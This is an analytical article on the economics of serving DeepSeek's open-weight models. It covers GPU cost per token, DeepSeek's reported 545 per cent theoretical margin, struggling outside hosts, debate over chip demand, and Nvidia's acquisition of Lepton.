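DeepSeek's free weights gave inference providers a first-rate model that they had not paid to train. They all got the same model, so they had little to compete on except price and service. Investors worried that efficient models would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on 27 January 2025. A search found no comment by Jia on that fall, on the profit margin DeepSeek published in March 2025, or on the argument by You Yang, founder of a Chinese hosting company, that selling access to models is a bad business in China.

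### What it costs to produce a token

A server with eight GPUs at $2 an hour each costs $16 an hour. In LMSYS's test of V3, each server wrote 22,300 tokens a second, or about 80 million an hour:

cost per million output tokens = $16 ÷ 80 ≈ $0.20

The rent is fixed, so the cost per token rises quickly as usage falls.

| Share of capacity in use | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0.20 |
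| 50% | $0.40 |
| 20% | $1.00 |
| 10% | $2.00 |

In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million output tokens for V3 and $2.19 for R1. A host that matched the V3 price would need to use about 18 per cent of its capacity to cover the cost of generating output.

The table leaves out the cost of the servers that process prompts. At LMSYS's processing speed, they add at least $0.085 per million input tokens, though providers charge for input too. The low costs also depend on running a large group of servers. LMSYS used nine to generate output, and renting them would cost about $1.26 million a year even if nobody used them.

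Suppose one host uses half its capacity, charges $0.60 per million output tokens, and makes $0.20 on each million. A newcomer that uses a tenth of its capacity loses $1.40 per million at the same price. It needs more customers to lower its cost per token, but it would struggle to attract them if it charged more for the same model. This is the chicken-and-egg problem from Jia's 2024 talk, except that with V3 a host has to fill dozens of expensive GPUs instead of one cheap card.

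The computer scientist Andrew Ng welcomed this kind of competition. In *Three takeaways from DeepSeek's big week*, he argued that open weights were turning large models into a commodity, a product that buyers can get from many interchangeable sellers. That is better for companies that build applications on the models than for those that sell the tokens.

At first, competition among hosts did not bring prices down to DeepSeek's level. In early 2025 the American hosts Together AI and Fireworks charged $7 and $8 per million tokens for R1. Some customers probably paid the premium to keep their data off Chinese servers. But the hosts may not have made much profit even at those prices. In LMSYS's comparison, servers using the older way of dividing up the model generated text 5.2 times more slowly, which implies a cost of about $1 per million tokens on a full server and $10 on one at a tenth of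 capacity.

### DeepSeek's 545 per cent margin

DeepSeek reported a "theoretical" profit margin of 545 per cent for V3 and R1 on 1 March 2025, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek reveals theoretical 545% profit margins on its AI models* (2025). The Chinese news site Huanqiu gives the two numbers behind it. Running the models for a day cost $87,072 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, and the tokens would have brought in $562,027 if DeepSeek had sold them all at R1's price:

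margin = ($562,027 − $87,072) ÷ $87,072 = 5.45

This is profit as a percentage of cost. The more usual measure is profit as a percentage of revenue, which is about 85 per cent. The cost is equivalent to running about 1,800 GPUs all day.

DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* explains that the company charged for only some of its services and offered the chatbot for free. V3 was also cheaper than R1. Fifteen per cent of the theoretical revenue would have covered the day's computing, but DeepSeek also had to pay for research and staff.

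The research firm Sacra estimates DeepSeek's total revenue for 2025 at about $7 million. At that one day's rate, theoretical revenue would be $205 million a year and the computing bill $32 million. If usage stayed near that level, DeepSeek's actual revenue covered less than a quarter of the cost of serving its users. The comparison is rough, since usage surely changed and Sacra is estimating a private company's income from outside. Still, the 545 per cent figure is better evidence that DeepSeek could produce tokens cheaply than that it was making money.

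### Why outside hosts struggled

Luchen, You Yang's company, gave up on selling access to DeepSeek's models within weeks. It launched an R1 service on Huawei's Ascend chips in early February 2025, with a free trial. On 1 March it announced that it would close the service in a week and offered refunds. unwire.hk (2025) cites a report by the Chinese portal Sina in which people close to the company blamed costs. DeepSeek had published parts of its serving software, but outside hosts still could not get their costs as low as DeepSeek's.

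You Yang dismissed the 545 per cent calculation as useless for reference and, according to Huanqiu, warned that companies hosting the models faced large losses. He was right that other hosts couldn't expect DeepSeek's margin, although he was defending the closure of a service that had lasted a month on Huawei chips, which is a poor test of the whole business. DeepSeek had enough users to occupy 1,800 GPUs and engineers who had designed the model and the serving software together. A host with costs per token five times as high would have a margin of 29 per cent instead of 545 per cent, even if it sold every token at R1's full price.

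Liang reportedly made a similar point to investors in May 2026. According to Huxiu's unconfirmed transcript of the meeting, he said that DeepSeek sets its prices to recover its hardware costs in ten months. Outside hosts cannot profit at those prices, he reportedly said, so publishing the weights does not hurt DeepSeek's own sales.

A server that pays for itself in ten months and runs for four years brings in nearly five times what it cost, before electricity and other running costs. A host with DeepSeek's efficiency and traffic could be very profitable at those prices. If Liang's remark is accurate, other hosts must be far less efficient, use far less of their server capacity, or pay much more for their chips.

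His remark may already be out of date. At the start of August 2026, Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* presented the cheap V4 Flash as a sign that capable models were becoming a commodity. Later that summer, according to Sacra, DeepSeek raised its prices to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their previous level. Sacra estimates that DeepSeek's annualised revenue rose from $500 million in August to $1 billion in September. A host that was breaking even before the increase could now charge less than DeepSeek and still make a good profit, if its own costs had not risen.

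Some hosts did find customers. GMI Cloud, an inference provider that launched in March 2025, reports in its blog post *Revisiting DeepSeek's Impact* that DeepSeek models received about 72 per cent of the requests on its platform on one day that September. More than half of all requests went to the March version of V3, although GMI also offered the newer V3.1. Open weights let a host keep selling an old version for as long as customers want it, which helps businesses that have tested their products on that version and don't want the model's behaviour to change. However, GMI was advertising its own growth, and the request counts don't show whether GMI made a profit.

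Zhong Xinlong, the CCID researcher, told Science and Technology Daily that he expects customers to increasingly buy tokens of a guaranteed quality and speed instead of GPU-hours, so providers will compete more directly on the cost of producing each million of those tokens. That favours providers with efficient software and steady traffic over those that simply have many GPUs to rent out.

### Whether cheaper models reduce demand for chips

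Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value on 27 January, a record, according to Obsolete's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies*. Investors reasoned that if a laboratory could match the leading models with a fraction of the computing power, the industry might have ordered too many chips.

Whether that follows depends on how much more people use a cheaper product:

spending on computing = number of tokens × computing cost per token

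If the cost per token halves, spending falls unless people use at least twice as many tokens. When greater efficiency raises total use, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

AI may well be in this position. Companies can use a cheap model for jobs that would not have been worth the money before, such as checking every document they receive. CITIC, a Chinese financial group, made a similar argument after DeepSeek published its margin, according to Huanqiu. R1 also used more computing per question because it reasoned at length. TMTPost's *Nvidia CEO Calls Concern over DeepSeek R1 "Completely Wrong"* reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said it used 100 times as much and called the market's reading of R1 "completely wrong". On his figure, even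 if engineers cut the computing per token to a tenth, a reasoning answer would still need ten times as much as an ordinary one used to.

Huang said much the same in August 2026, when Nvidia released a free model of its own, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026). Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when the models that run on them are free. But it was also spending its own money on models to give away, so it probably believed the argument.

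But demand may not grow fast enough to make up for falling prices. Obsolete also argues that cheap models squeeze the profits of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's comparable model, o1, cost about 27 times as much as R1, which put pressure on OpenAI to cut its prices. These companies pay for a lot of the world's AI computing, partly with investors' money. If the investors stopped expecting a return, chip orders could fall even while people used more tokens than ever.

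The first evidence favoured Huang. At the end of January 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that the price of renting an H100 was soaring, as one would expect if hosts were rushing to offer the new models. A month later, Nvidia announced record annual revenue of $130.5 billion and "extraordinary" demand for its new Blackwell chips, according to *Jensen Huang hails DeepSeek, touts ‘extraordinary’ Blackwell demand after Nvidia crushes earnings* (McKenna, 2025). The revenue figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nvidia's financial year had ended on 26 January, the day before its shares fell.

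Spending by the big cloud companies is a better test because it covers a longer period. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The plans listed in Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026. Cheap open models did not cause the early collapse in spending that investors had feared.

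It is much harder to say whether DeepSeek increased the spending. The cloud companies had ordered many of the chips and started many of the buildings before R1 came out. Some of the money has nothing to do with AI, and much of the rest pays for training new models or running closed ones. Nobody can observe whether spending would have grown faster or more slowly without DeepSeek.

Rental prices can mislead too. In *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*, Martindale (December 2026) reported that GPU rents had fallen in Asia after the United States shut down routes for smuggling chips to China. Chips bound for China had probably ended up for rent elsewhere. Someone who saw only the prices might have concluded that demand for AI was weakening.

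### What happened to Lepton

Nvidia bought Lepton in the spring of 2025, about two months after R1's release. SemiAnalysis later put the price at $700 million, or roughly $35 million for each of Lepton's 20 or so employees. Nvidia's reasons seem to have had little to do with open models, so the deal doesn't prove that such models had made hosting valuable. 智东西 cites the American outlet The Information, which suggested that Nvidia wanted to compete with Amazon and Google in cloud software because both companies were developing and renting out alternatives to Nvidia's chips.

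In May 2025 Nvidia launched DGX Cloud Lepton, a marketplace where developers could rent tens of thousands of GPUs from different cloud companies. 梦晨 cites reports that it had largely stopped serving outside customers by the middle of the year. According to the same account, the team spent its time on interface changes and never solved multi-tenancy, which means letting many customers safely share the same machines.

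On 29 June 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Jia had left Nvidia. According to Huxiu's *创始人贾扬清从英伟达离职，英伟达收购LeptonAI仅一年即决裂* (2026), SemiAnalysis gave three reasons: the service had disappointed Huang, there were problems delivering the product, and the two men disagreed about publishing its code. Nvidia had reportedly promised to open-source Lepton's core platform and then refused. 梦晨 suggests this was because competitors could have used Lepton's scheduling software to manage chips that Nvidia did not make.

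Jia did not directly answer a reporter's question about his departure, and 智东西 presents parts of the story as guesswork. It notes that founders usually receive their shares in such a sale over several years. By leaving after about a year, Jia either gave up a lot of money or had negotiated unusually quick payment.

In early June, Hyperbolic, which runs a GPU marketplace much like Lepton's, announced Jia as an adviser. In July he introduced Intent Lab, whose main product, Fleet, is a team of AI agents that writes software from a short description. One of its first three results was an inference engine for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Fleet reworked Nvidia's serving software from a one-sentence instruction, and 梦晨 reports a speed-up of 6.3 times with no human involvement.

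Lepton's history doesn't show whether hosting open models is a good business, because Nvidia bought the company before the market had tested it for long and then used it for something else. Fleet's engine may matter more to other hosts. Much of DeepSeek's advantage over them came from software that took skilled engineers months to write. If agents can write equally good software for any new model, that advantage will shrink, and a host's costs will depend mainly on what it pays for chips and electricity and how busy it keeps its servers.
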